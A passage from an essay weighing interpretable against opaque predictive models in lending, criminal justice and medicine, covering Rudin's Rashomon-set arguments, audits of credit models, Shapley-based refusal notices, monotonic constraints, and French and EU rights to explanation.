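Rudin's own interest in readable models came from a similar experience. She worked on predicting fires and explosions in New York City's manholes, using cable records from the 1880s and barely legible repair tickets. In an AIhub interview, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she calls her first attempt with an opaque model "a disaster". On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. But the power company's engineers could read the simple models, and their comments helped her team correct the data, which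 improved accuracy more than changing the algorithm had.

When Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, she means that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. She is mainly talking about structured data, which fits in a spreadsheet with meaningful columns such as income or number of prior arrests. She complains that DARPA, the US defense research agency, illustrated the supposed trade-off with a smooth curve that had no data behind it and no units on either axis. She also blames academic publishing, because journals favor new algorithms that beat old ones, which gives researchers little reason to tune the old ones properly.

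### A three-rule rival to COMPAS

Rudin's favorite example is the short rule list for rearrest from Florida. An algorithm called CORELS found it by looking for the list that minimizes

*share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules*

The λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If it is 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. The number of possible lists is enormous, but CORELS can rule out most of them without checking each one. It found the best list for the data from Broward County in under a minute.

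| | COMPAS | Rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | more than 130 | age, prior offences and, optionally, sex |
| Who can see the rule | the owner | anyone |
| Price | expensive license | free |
| Error rates in Broward County | similar | similar |

Suppose the list flags a 22-year-old because his file shows two prior offences, the minimum for a flag at his age, but one of them belongs to another man with the same name. He can work out in a minute that with the correct count of one, no rule applies to him and the prediction changes. The list flags a 19-year-old man whatever his record, so correcting his file would not change the prediction. He can still argue that his age and sex should not count against him, whereas with COMPAS he would not know how much they counted.

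Experts designed COMPAS from surveys, not with machine learning. Comparing it with the rule list shows that defendants in Broward County gained nothing from its secrecy, but it can't show how accurately a large modern model would have predicted reoffending from the same data. For that, Rudin relies on other studies, in which standard machine learning and interpretable models did about equally well.

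### Why a simple model is probably among the good ones

Rudin argues that results like this aren't luck. Her argument relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that perform about equally well on a problem. If this set is large and varied, it probably includes at least one simple model.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turn this into mathematics. They choose a tolerance, *θ*, and count a model as good if

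*its error ≤ the lowest error + θ*

If 1 percent of 100,000 possible models are good, a random sample of 526 has a more than 99 percent chance of containing at least one good model. If only 0.1 percent are good, the sample has to be about ten times as large (5,156). So when good models are more common, a smaller sample is likely to contain one.

Simple models aren't drawn at random, so the three researchers offer a second version with more realistic assumptions. They assume that every complex model has a simple one close to it, meaning one that gives nearly the same predictions, and that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in error. Under these assumptions, if the good complex models spread over a wide enough region, some simple models must lie inside it.

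*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such a set in lending. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict default from borrowers' credit histories, and then explain it. On these data, boosted trees reached an AUC of 0.789, an eight-layer neural network 0.792, and an interpretable additive model 0.806. Each figure varied by more than 0.02 between test samples, so the three models performed about equally well.

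The models were nonetheless very different. When the researchers scrambled one factor, an outside estimate of the borrower's risk, the boosted trees' loss rose by 18 percent and the additive model's by only 1 percent. A decision tree with just seven end points got about 72 percent of cases right, the same as the opaque models. (A lender choosing among these models would also be choosing which reasons its rejected applicants receive.)

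*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) retells a 2001 exchange between Breiman, the statistician who named the Rashomon effect, and Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at FICO. Breiman thought that accurate models generally had to be complex. Hoadley replied that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman called this an exception, but Rudin thinks such results are the norm. She suspects that Breiman was thinking only of linear models and the rough decision trees that 1984 computers could build, both much weaker than today's interpretable models.

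### How noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives noise, meaning randomness in outcomes, as a reason Rashomon sets tend to be large for data about people. Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime depends partly on chance events that no file contains.

Suppose one model is wrong for 10 percent of people and another for 12 percent. If chance then flips the outcome for one person in five, the error rates rise to 26 and 27.2 percent, and the gap between the models shrinks from 2 points to 1.2. In a test on 1,000 people, the typical random error in a measured error rate also grows, from about 0.9 points to 1.4. The first model is still better, but the test can hardly detect the difference.

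The next step in the argument is that noise leads analysts to simpler models. Complex models can fit more of the chance events in the training data, so the noisier the data, the further their performance on new cases falls below their training results. A careful analyst notices this when she tests the model on data she held back, and switches to a simpler type of model. A larger share of these simpler models are good, because each increase in complexity adds many more bad models than good ones. With such a large share of good models, she may be able to find one that is simpler still.

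The evidence for these steps is part proof and part experiment. Semenova and colleagues prove that noise makes measured error more variable and, for one type of linear regression, that it increases the share of good models. They also found that across 19 datasets this share fell as models got more complex, and that adding noise generally increased the number of good small trees. They admit that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

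### What the argument doesn't prove

In the random-draw version, "simpler" only means that the model comes from a smaller group, so Aisha may still be unable to read it. Semenova, Rudin and Parr also acknowledge that nobody can check this version's key assumption in practice. The second version has a similar gap, because a decision tree can imitate almost any model if it has enough branches, but a tree with 10,000 branches is no use to her. The closeness assumption has to hold for trees with seven or perhaps thirty end points, and whether it does depends on the data.

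Noise also matters less when there is more data. With 100,000 test cases instead of 1,000, the random error in the example falls from 1.4 points to 0.14, and the 1.2-point gap is easy to see. Academic datasets often contain a few thousand people, while a large bank has records on millions. The amount of noise also depends on what the data includes. A job loss looks random if the file contains only income and debts. If the lender can also see bank transactions, it may notice that the paychecks have stopped, and a complex model would have more patterns to find.

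Choosing the tolerance is also a value judgment. Even a *θ* of one percentage point allows 10,000 extra mistakes a year in a system that makes a million decisions a year.

Finally, someone has to find the simple model. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, reports that listing all the good models still takes immense memory and computing time, even for small decision trees. It offers a much faster approximation that usually finds almost all of them. The problem is therefore solvable, but a company that gives up too soon may sincerely believe that no good simple model exists.

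I expect the theory to persuade a lender to look for an interpretable model, but it doesn't guarantee that the lender will find one.

### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's main proposal is to ban opaque models where an interpretable one does equally well. Under this ban, a company that sold the opaque model anyway might be guilty of something like false advertising. Because firms make money by keeping their formulas secret, she suggests paying the developer of an interpretable model a lump sum and then releasing the model to the public. She also warns that applying the ban too broadly could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would do some good.

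Her second proposal is weaker. It would let organizations keep their opaque models if they reported how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they gained from the opaque model, and sellers would have to at least try interpretable methods.

In November 2023 Rudin took the first proposal to the US Senate. In *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, she asked for a ban on opaque models in life-changing decisions, except where nobody can build an equally accurate interpretable model. The ban would cover at least bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions. She also allowed exceptions for models that are always right and for those whose results a person can easily check.

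Both proposals would be hard to enforce. Rudin complains that researchers tune rival algorithms badly to make their own look good, and a company with an opaque product to sell has an even stronger motive. Outsiders could challenge COMPAS because the Broward County data were public, but a bank's loan records aren't. A regulator would probably have to give independent researchers access to the data, or run the comparison itself. It would also have to decide how close two models must be to count as equal, which neither proposal specifies.

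### France's limits on automated decisions

French law comes fairly close to Rudin's position for one kind of decision. In January 2018, *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) added a duty to a data protection bill. A public body that lets an algorithm decide an individual case must control the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled her case. A group of senators challenged the bill before France's constitutional court, which ruled on 12 June in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC* (Conseil constitutionnel, 2018).

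The court let public bodies make some fully automated decisions. They may not rely solely on an algorithm that uses sensitive personal data, that can revise its own rules without their control and validation, or whose workings they have to keep secret for reasons such as national security. They must say that an algorithm made the decision, and if the person appeals, they must reconsider without relying on the algorithm alone.

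The ruling is stricter than Rudin's mandate in one respect, because a public body can't avoid the conditions by showing that its algorithm is more accurate. But it wouldn't help Aisha, since her bank isn't a public body. It also doesn't ban machine learning. A neural network that engineers train once and then freeze doesn't revise its own rules, and officials could approve each new version. The duty to explain could still rule out such a network, depending on whether a court would accept a post-hoc explanation as detailed and intelligible.

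An agency can also avoid the limits on relying solely on an automated system by involving an official. According to a report published by the French government site Vie publique, courts and researchers continue to question how much the human contributes to "partly automated" decisions.

### If interpretable models turn out to be less accurate

Rudin's mandate restricts companies only while interpretable models perform as well as opaque ones, and in some cases they already fall slightly short. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compares an opaque model with an AUC of 0.917 to an additive one with 0.900, and concludes that the evidence leans against Rudin. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system for allocating donated kidneys that decides 93.5 percent of cases with readable rules and leaves the rest to XGBoost. By the researchers'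 measure, its decisions were on average 9.1 percent worse than using XGBoost for everything. Most of the difference came from harder cases, and on the clearest ones the rules did essentially as well as XGBoost.

Rudin's own mandate, as worded, would require her to allow the opaque model in such cases. She might first ask whether anyone had tried hard enough to find a better interpretable model, since a gap of 0.017 between one opaque model and one additive model doesn't show that none exists. She could also cite the pneumonia records to question whether the extra accuracy was real.

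A third option is to allow larger interpretable models. Rudin describes a lender with hundreds of short rules for refusal, such as "credit history too short and at least one bad past trade". A rejected applicant would need to see only the rule that applied to her, not the whole collection, and that rule would be the true and complete reason for the refusal. The lender could then use a more complex model without post-hoc explanations. But several rules may apply to the same person, so the lender would have to show her all of them. Otherwise, she might disprove one and still not get the loan.

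Her recent statements don't make clear how much accuracy she would give up for interpretability. In 2024 she and her colleagues wrote that opaque models have no performance advantage over interpretable ones in many domains. In 2025 she limited the claim to noisy problems and agreed that neural networks dominate image recognition and language. According to INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), a report on her keynote that April, she said there was no justification for defaulting to opaque models when interpretable ones do just as well. But she also presented a simpler breast cancer prediction model that did only "nearly as well" as the opaque original. She clearly thought the lower accuracy was worth accepting because the simpler model showed doctors where the warning sign was.

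*Epistemic Compression* (2026), which also defends interpretable models, predicts that in trials by 2029, large opaque models will often fail to beat simple hospital risk scores by a clinically significant margin, which it sets at 0.05 AUC. By that standard, a hospital could keep its simple score even if an opaque model's AUC were 0.03 higher. This position is more demanding than Rudin's mandate, and its supporters would have to defend the simple score's extra errors.

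Language models make the question harder. In August 2026 Rudin told AIhub that researchers have no idea how to make them interpretable, because nobody knows what interpretability would mean for them. She accepts opaque models where mistakes don't matter much or where a person can correct the output, as when software outlines organs on a scan and a doctor fixes the lines. A prediction that Aisha will default is different because nobody can check it for years, and if the bank refuses her, nobody ever can. But if a language model could read her whole application and predict default better than any scorecard, the mandate would let the bank use it, and she would again have to rely on a post-hoc explanation.

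## The case for allowing complex models and explaining them afterwards

People who hold the middle position would let the bank use that language model, provided the bank could work out why the model refused Aisha and tell her. They think a lender can meet its duty to give reasons with any model whose decisions it can explain. Regulation B already treats human judgment in roughly this way. Nobody can fully trace a loan officer's thinking, but a bank may rely on the officer's judgment as long as the reasons it gives come from what the officer reviewed.

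This works only if regulators can supervise models they can't read in full, and lenders can get true reasons for individual refusals from those models.

### Supervising a lender from a summary of its model

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Blattner, Nelson and Spiess ask when a regulator should ban complex models and when it should allow and audit them. The results below come from their 2023 revision.

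In their setup, a lender builds the model that predicts repayment most accurately. A regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller differences between racial groups or a model that holds up in a recession. The lender's model may have hundreds of inputs, so the regulator sees only a summary. The summary is a linear regression of the model's predictions on a few variables, which gives each variable a single weight.

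If the regulator bans complexity, the lender has to use a linear formula with a few variables, and the regulator can read the formula and dictate every weight. If it audits instead, the lender may use any model, but the regulator dictates the weights that have to appear in the summary. Blattner and colleagues prove that a lender under audit will end up with

*the regulator's weights on the summary variables + everything else the lender's own model had learned*

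Under an audit, the regulator therefore has to put up with any disagreement that the summary misses. Under a ban there is no disagreement left, but the regulator loses whatever a simple formula can't express. If *f* is the lender's ideal model and *fᴾ* is the regulator's, the ban is better when

*average of (the part of f − fᴾ that the summary misses)² > average of (the part of fᴾ that the simple formula misses)²*

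The paper illustrates this with two yes-or-no facts about an applicant, whether she has defaulted before and whether she has a home-equity credit line. People with a credit line are more likely to repay in good times but less likely to in a recession. Suppose the summary covers only past defaults. The lender's model adds 4 points to the chance of repayment for a credit line, while the regulator, who worries about recessions, would subtract 2. (These numbers are invented.) The audit leaves a disagreement of 6 points, or 36 when squared. A ban would remove the credit line from the model and leave it 2 points from the regulator's ideal, or 4 when squared, so the regulator should choose the ban.

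If the regulator would instead add 3 points, the audit is better, because it leaves a disagreement of 1 point while the ban leaves one of 3. The ban would leave an even larger disagreement if the two facts interacted, because the simple formula would omit the interaction too.

In the recession case, the regulator could also put the credit line into the summary, then dictate the −2 and let the lender keep the rest of its model. Many explanation tools pick the variables that best describe a model's overall behavior. Blattner and colleagues instead recommend a targeted summary, which uses the variables that best describe the disagreement between the regulator and the lender. For a regulator concerned about racial gaps, these are the variables that best predict an applicant's race, even if they do little to predict repayment.

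They conclude that a ban is rarely the best choice, because the disagreement would have to be about as large and complicated as the regulator's ideal model. But Rudin could accept the theorem and still reject this conclusion. If an interpretable model can express nearly everything in the regulator's ideal, the right-hand side of the condition is close to zero, and even a small hidden disagreement justifies the ban. The case for a ban therefore still depends on how much accuracy interpretable models give up.

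### The test on credit card borrowers

Blattner and colleagues then tried both policies on about 300,000 US credit bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012. They trained boosted trees on 80 percent of the files, using 518 variables, to predict who would repay over the next two years, and tested the results on the rest. They assumed the regulator wants to reduce the difference in average predicted repayment between minority borrowers and everyone else. They also calculated what the gap in approval rates would be if the lender approved anyone with at least an 85 percent predicted chance of repaying.

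| Model | Approval gap (points) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no constraint | 4.5 | 0.0934 |
| Boosted trees, audited with a general summary | 0.9 | 0.1025 |
| Boosted trees, audited with a targeted summary | about 0 | 0.1031 |
| Five-variable formula, lender's choice | 1.8 | 0.1103 |
| Five-variable formula, regulator's choice | 1.0 | 0.1142 |

The boosted trees with a targeted audit had a smaller approval gap and a smaller error than either simple formula. The regulator's simple formula had a slightly smaller difference in average predictions (3.5 points against 4.0), but Blattner and colleagues conclude that the lender and the regulator would both prefer the audited trees. However, the audit removed a little over half of the accuracy advantage that the unconstrained trees had over the lender's simple formula.

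The simple formula was also a weak baseline. A linear model with all 518 variables had an AUC of 0.860, against 0.867 for the boosted trees, and a squared error of 0.0959, so most of the simple formula's disadvantage came from having only five variables. Even a model that used only a commercial credit score had a squared error of 0.1031, the same as the trees with a targeted audit, although the score itself already combined many factors.

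A formula with 518 weights is too long to be readable, but a good scorecard or EBM with twenty or thirty factors might have come much closer to the boosted trees than the five-variable formula did. The researchers report the same pattern with ten and twenty variables, but only for linear formulas. The study is good evidence that an audit beats a very crude model, but much weaker evidence that it beats the models Rudin recommends.

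In a second test, the regulator cared only about how the model would perform in a recession. The researchers assumed that 50,000 people recently refused a card would all default in a recession and all repay in good times. In the recession, the audited trees had a squared error of about 0.156 with either summary, compared with 0.175 for the regulator's preferred simple formula.

None of this would help Aisha contest her refusal. The summary describes how the model treats borrowers on average, so her refusal could come from the part of the model outside the summary even if the regulator got exactly the weights it wanted. The setup also has nothing that corresponds to a wrong figure in a borrower's file. A US regulator would now find it harder to justify an audit for racial gaps, since the CFPB holds that ECOA doesn't cover unintentional ones. A lender needs another method to explain a single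 refusal.

### Dividing a refusal among its causes

Many lenders' explanations rely on Shapley values, which come from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the gains from a cooperative game fairly among its players. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) adapted the method to credit refusals at the US bank Wells Fargo.

In this method, the lender first picks a reference point, a set of facts that the model would approve. It then changes these facts one at a time into those of the refused applicant and notes how much each change raises the predicted risk. The result can depend on the order of the changes, so the lender averages each factor's effect over every possible order. The factors with the largest averages become the principal reasons. For an additive model, the order makes no difference, and the method reduces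 to the subtraction that lenders already do with scorecards.

Suppose a model estimates a default risk of 5 percent for applicants with a good income and a long credit history. The risk is 7 percent if only their income is low, 9 percent if only their history is short, and 25 percent if both are true. The lender refuses anyone above 10 percent. An applicant with a low income and a short history asks why she was refused, and the lender answers by comparing her with someone who has neither problem.

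| Order of changes | Added by low income | Added by short history |
|---|---|---|
| Income first (5% → 7% → 25%) | 2 points | 18 points |
| History first (5% → 9% → 25%) | 16 points | 4 points |
| Average | 9 points | 11 points |

The shares add up to the full difference of 20 points, and the notice would list short credit history and then low income. Both factors contributed, but the lender would have approved her with either problem alone. The true ground for the refusal was the combination, which the notice wouldn't mention. Of the 20 points, 14 appear only when both problems are present.

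A different model could produce the same notice. The table below compares the model above (model A) with an additive model (model B) in which a low income always adds 9 points and a short history always adds 11.

| Applicant | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 5%, approve | 5%, approve |
| Low income only | 7%, approve | 14%, refuse |
| Short history only | 9%, approve | 16%, refuse |
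| Both | 25%, refuse | 25%, refuse |

Now suppose the bank has her income wrong and it is actually good. Correcting it gets her the loan under model A, but under model B it lowers her risk to 16 percent and the bank still refuses her. She can't tell from the notice whether the correction is worth fighting for. Someone who has both problems and wants to qualify next year also can't tell whether she has to fix one or both.

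The lender could probably fix this by listing "low income combined with a short credit history" as a single reason. Shapley values don't show the lender this combination, because the method gives each factor its own share. A two-line notice based on an EBM with the same 14-point interaction would also hide the combination, but the EBM has a separate term for the pair, which anyone with access to the model could look up.

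Real models have more than two factors, and each added factor doubles the number of calculations the method needs. Ten factors take 1,024 calculations and twenty take about a million, which Nair and colleagues consider manageable. For more than twenty, they suggest combining related factors into groups.

Grouping also keeps the lender from changing the number of accounts that are 60 days late without changing the number that are 30 days late. Doing so can create an applicant who couldn't exist, and the model's prediction for her may be meaningless. In the case study, which used simulated credit card data, one refused applicant had a default risk of 86 percent. Taken separately, her three measures of late payment accounted for 31, 17 and 29 percent of the difference from the reference point, and her short credit history accounted for 27 percent. As a group, the late payment measures accounted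 for 76 percent, which makes the notice much clearer.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

The reasons also depend on the reference point, which Nair and colleagues leave to the lender. Under model A, the lender could compare the refused applicant with an approved one who has a low income but a long history. Her short history would then account for the whole 18-point difference, and the notice wouldn't mention income. If the lender compared her with an approved applicant who has a good income but a short history, the notice would list only income. Of the approved applicants, this second one is closest to the cutoff, at 9 percent, so a lender using the near-the-pass-mark method in the CFPB's comments would arguably choose that comparison.

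A scorecard lender also has to choose whom to compare an applicant with, so the problem isn't limited to opaque models, but it can be large. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured it for boosted trees on simulated credit records in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*. (Sudjianto also worked on the Wells Fargo method.) They compared each refused applicant with a random sample of people who had narrowly passed, and then with the narrow passers whose records were most similar to the applicant's. The leading reason changed for 32 percent of refusals. Replacing the model's estimates with the true risks, which were known because the data were simulated, changed it for only about 7 percent.

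In the most extreme reported case, an applicant had recently fallen seriously behind on an account and was using 53 percent of her card limit. When she was compared with the random sample, late payment was by far the largest factor and her card debt counted very slightly in her favor. When she was compared with the similar group, card debt became the leading reason, even though the model and her file were the same. Everyone in that group had also paid late, but on average they used only 27 percent of their limits.

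Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the shares always add up to the difference in scores, but this doesn't show that the lender chose an appropriate comparison. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) reconstructs the Wells Fargo procedure to examine what would justify treating its largest shares as the principal reasons.

This matters for the middle position because its supporters promise applicants the true reasons. The lender in the example could send any of three accurate notices and pick the one the applicant is least likely to dispute. A regulator could limit this by prescribing the comparison group. A separate question is whether the standard methods get the contributions right on realistic models. The CFPB doubted this in its 2022 footnote, and researchers have tested it directly.

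### Ruling out bad patterns in advance

A lender can also keep a complex model but restrict what it can learn. With a monotonic constraint, the prediction can move in only one direction as a given factor increases. For example, a lender can ensure that a better payment record never lowers an applicant's score, whatever else is in the applicant's file.

In boosted trees, the constraint applies while the algorithm builds each tree. The algorithm repeatedly splits borrowers into groups, such as those with more than two missed payments and those with two or fewer. If a split would give the group with fewer missed payments a higher predicted risk, the algorithm discards that split. It also limits later splits so that they can't reverse the order. Since every tree satisfies the constraint, their sum does too.

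In *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, Koklev (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose under monotonicity constraints. He trained boosted trees with and without the constraints on five public datasets, using three software libraries.

| Dataset | Training cases | Factors constrained | Average loss of AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.2% |
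| Taiwanese credit cards | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 1.1% |
| Polish company bankruptcies | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.4% |
| German consumer credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | 0.3% |

The losses are percentages of the original AUC, so a loss of 0.1 percent would lower an AUC of 0.7000 to 0.6993. The German test set was too small to show whether there was any loss. On the Polish data, the constraints also made the predicted probabilities less accurate, increasing squared error by 12.9 percent. Koklev concludes that constraints barely reduce performance in large loan portfolios. That seems plausible, but his two largest datasets also had the fewest factors, so size may not be the only explanation.

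Constraints can even improve a model's performance. In the Wells Fargo study, a constrained neural network had an AUC of 0.797 on new cases, compared with 0.787 for an unconstrained one. The unconstrained network did slightly better on its training data, which suggests that it had learned some noise.

Nair and colleagues argue that every credit model should have such constraints, since a lender can't give a sensible reason for a refusal if the model counts paying on time against applicants. Constraints would also make US notices easier to understand. If predicted risk can never rise with income or fall with the size of the loan, the backwards pattern that Schwartz and colleagues found can't occur. An applicant whose notice lists only "income" can then safely assume that hers was too low.

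If the bank's model had a constraint on the debt-to-income ratio, Aisha would know that correcting hers from 48 to 31 percent couldn't hurt her, but not whether it would be enough to change the decision.

Constraints don't solve the problem of combinations. Model A satisfies them, because a low income and a short history each raise the risk in every case, but its notice is still misleading. Constraints also block only the patterns that someone has thought to forbid. A hospital could have required that asthma never lower a pneumonia patient's predicted risk, but only if it had already suspected the problem, which researchers found by reading an interpretable model.

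Nair and colleagues also require that small changes in a person's circumstances cause only small changes in predicted risk. Boosted trees can fail this requirement because they divide people into groups and may put two nearly identical applicants in different ones. A traditional scorecard can fail it too. If utilization below 30 percent earns 40 points and anything higher earns 25, two otherwise identical applicants at 29 and 31 percent get scores 15 points apart. The rule is legible, but the lender would struggle to justify it to the applicant at 31 percent.

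### The EU's right to an explanation

EU law is now close to the middle position. The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a phone company refused a €10-a-month mobile contract to a woman identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy.

CK asked the agency how it had reached this result. It told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally, and it sent her a score showing very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was inadequate. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a court in Vienna asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to tell her under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

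In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that a person subject to a fully automated decision has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The main purpose of this right is to let her give her own view and contest the decision. The court said, as the CFPB had in 2022, that a complex process doesn't excuse a company from explaining it, but it did not require any particular type of model.

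The court also said that a company can't satisfy the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. A one-page points table might be enough, but publishing the parameters of a neural network wouldn't be, and the formula for COMPAS, with its 130 factors, might not be either.

The national court may find it enough for the agency to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. This would work well for the applicant under model A. The lender could tell her that it would have approved her with either a higher income or a longer history. That is exactly true, and it shows her that the combination was the problem. Under model B, the lender would have to tell her that she needed both.

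When a decision depends on hundreds of factors, however, many different changes would have reversed it, and the court didn't specify who chooses among them. A bank could truthfully tell Aisha that it would have approved a smaller mortgage, without mentioning the debt-to-income ratio she would need to know about.

Another part of the GDPR could give Aisha some help. The court noted that people have a separate right to see the personal data a company holds about them, so that they can check it. In the EU, she could therefore ask for the 48 percent figure, which US federal law doesn't entitle her to. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the ruling, the explanation must also let her understand which data the company used and how it used them.

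Rudin complained that the GDPR didn't make clear whether an explanation has to be accurate. The words "actually applied" largely settle that, but enforcing them is harder. The Vienna court suspected that the agency's account of CK's score was false, and it asked whether she had a right to enough information to check. Its expert wanted the agency to give her the formula, the value assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers.

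The Court of Justice didn't give CK a right to all of this. If a company objects that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law can't rule out access whenever a trade secret is involved, as it generally had.

This could work well for a scoring formula with a few factors, since an expert could recalculate CK's score in an afternoon and compare it with what the agency had told her. With a large neural network, the expert could rerun the model to confirm the score and to check any statement about what would have changed it. But if the company had given CK a list of the main reasons, rerunning the model once wouldn't show whether the list was right, and the court didn't say what test the expert should use.

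## The case for putting accuracy first

People who put accuracy first would give the expert in CK's case the easier job of checking the agency's results rather than its reasons, by comparing old scores with whether the people who got them went on to pay their bills. If a model has a good record, and a better one than the alternatives, they would let companies use it even if nobody can explain how it works. They think making a model readable is not worth extra mistakes, because those mistakes also affect people.

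### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilize moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. London thinks it is reasonable to use such drugs, because in medicine the results of careful testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them.

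Some medical theories have done a lot of harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from coming back. A series of trials eventually showed that they were wrong. A patient who asked her surgeon why he recommended the operation would have been told his real reason clearly, but that reason was wrong. So legible grounds can be bad grounds, although other doctors could test this one because surgeons had stated it.

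London adds that doctors' own judgment is fairly opaque. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for an elderly patient with several other illnesses often has no trial that fits the case, and relies on associations that nobody else can inspect. The accuracy of software is easier to measure. London wants regulators to treat a model much like a drug, limiting it to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Researchers would first compare it with current practice in trials, and hospitals would keep checking it afterwards. He thinks a general preference for simpler models will lead to deaths unless its supporters can show that patients get something in return.

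London also disputes the usual lesson of the pneumonia records. The model that rated asthma patients as low-risk was right about who tends to die *under normal care*, which for those patients meant intensive care. The hospital needed to know who would die if sent home, which couldn't be determined from the data. London's remedy is to work out what can be predicted from the data and test the model on that. But without a readable model, discovering the mismatch might have required a trial that sent asthma patients home.

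London's argument works best where a doctor still makes the decision. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), finds compelling reasons against opaque systems that act on their own, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

### Why a refused applicant is not like a patient

A patient who takes lithium has agreed to it. She and her doctor both want her to get better, and she can usually stop if the drug doesn't help. Aisha had no say in the bank's choice of model, and the model's accuracy mainly protects the bank's money. The bank may also have little reason to avoid wrongly refusing her. In the invented cutoff example, 120 more wrongful refusals changed the lender's profit by only $1,000.

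The record is also less complete than a drug's. In a drug trial, researchers follow the patients who don't get the drug as well as those who do. A lender that approves 600 of 1,000 applicants finds out which of the 600 repay, but not which of the other 400 would have. It could have a very low default rate and still be turning away hundreds of people who would have repaid.

To measure its wrongful refusals directly, the lender would have to lend to a random sample of the 400 anyway, perhaps 40 of them, and accept the losses. Without such an experiment, the lender has proved only that it is good at avoiding defaults, so anyone who wants proven records to replace reasons should probably insist on one.

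### The charge of a double standard

London's point about doctors also applies to other decision-makers. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that regulators will demand a kind of transparency from machines that humans have never provided. A judge can say how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing, but she can't observe how her brain arrived at those weights. According to the research they review, prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable. On lending, they quote a researcher who thinks a human credit checker is more likely to approve a well-groomed young applicant than an unshaven one.

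Zerilli and colleagues object in particular to a 2018 report by a committee of the UK House of Lords. The committee wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in areas such as law, medicine and finance, even if that meant some loss of accuracy. They reply that this could keep deep learning out of the fields that have the most to gain from it.

Psychology may explain part of the double standard. Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people worry more about opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide (research described in Young, 2022, for the British Psychological Society).

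Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out that argument in two premises before rejecting it. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders. The second is that, if this is so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. The second premise is easy to doubt, because if judges' stated reasons often hide their real ones, perhaps people should demand more from judges.

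Some demands are also much easier to meet with a machine. A bank can rerun its model on Aisha's file with the ratio corrected, as many times as she likes, but nobody can make a loan officer forget the first version of her file and decide again. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend higher standards of transparency for algorithms in some situations.

US credit law largely avoids holding models to a stricter standard than people, because a lender must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons whether a model or a loan officer made the decision. A ban on opaque models is more open to the charge of a double standard, because it would remove those models but keep loan officers, whose reasoning can't be inspected either.

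Zerilli and colleagues still support a right to explanation, and want explanations to consist of the sort of reasons people give each other, such as which factors counted most. That puts them quite close to the middle position. They also accept that stricter rules for AI would probably be justified once it was far more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since there would be little point in using it otherwise. If they are right, their objection to a double standard weakens as AI improves.

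Later critics extend the charge from individual deciders to institutions. Huang and Grote cite Taylor (2024) and Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) for the view that a right to explanation would demand far more transparency than service companies, public policy or even the best science now provides. These critics would therefore either change the right greatly or give it up. But lenders in the United States have had to give people reasons for about fifty years, so the demand is hardly new, at least in credit.

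### Simple rules and disadvantaged groups

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, argue that simple rules can be both less accurate and worse for disadvantaged groups. In their model, people with the same facts are equally likely to succeed regardless of group, but fewer people in the disadvantaged group than in the advantaged group have the most favorable facts. A simple rule ignores some of the facts, so it puts different people in the same category and gives them all the category's average score.

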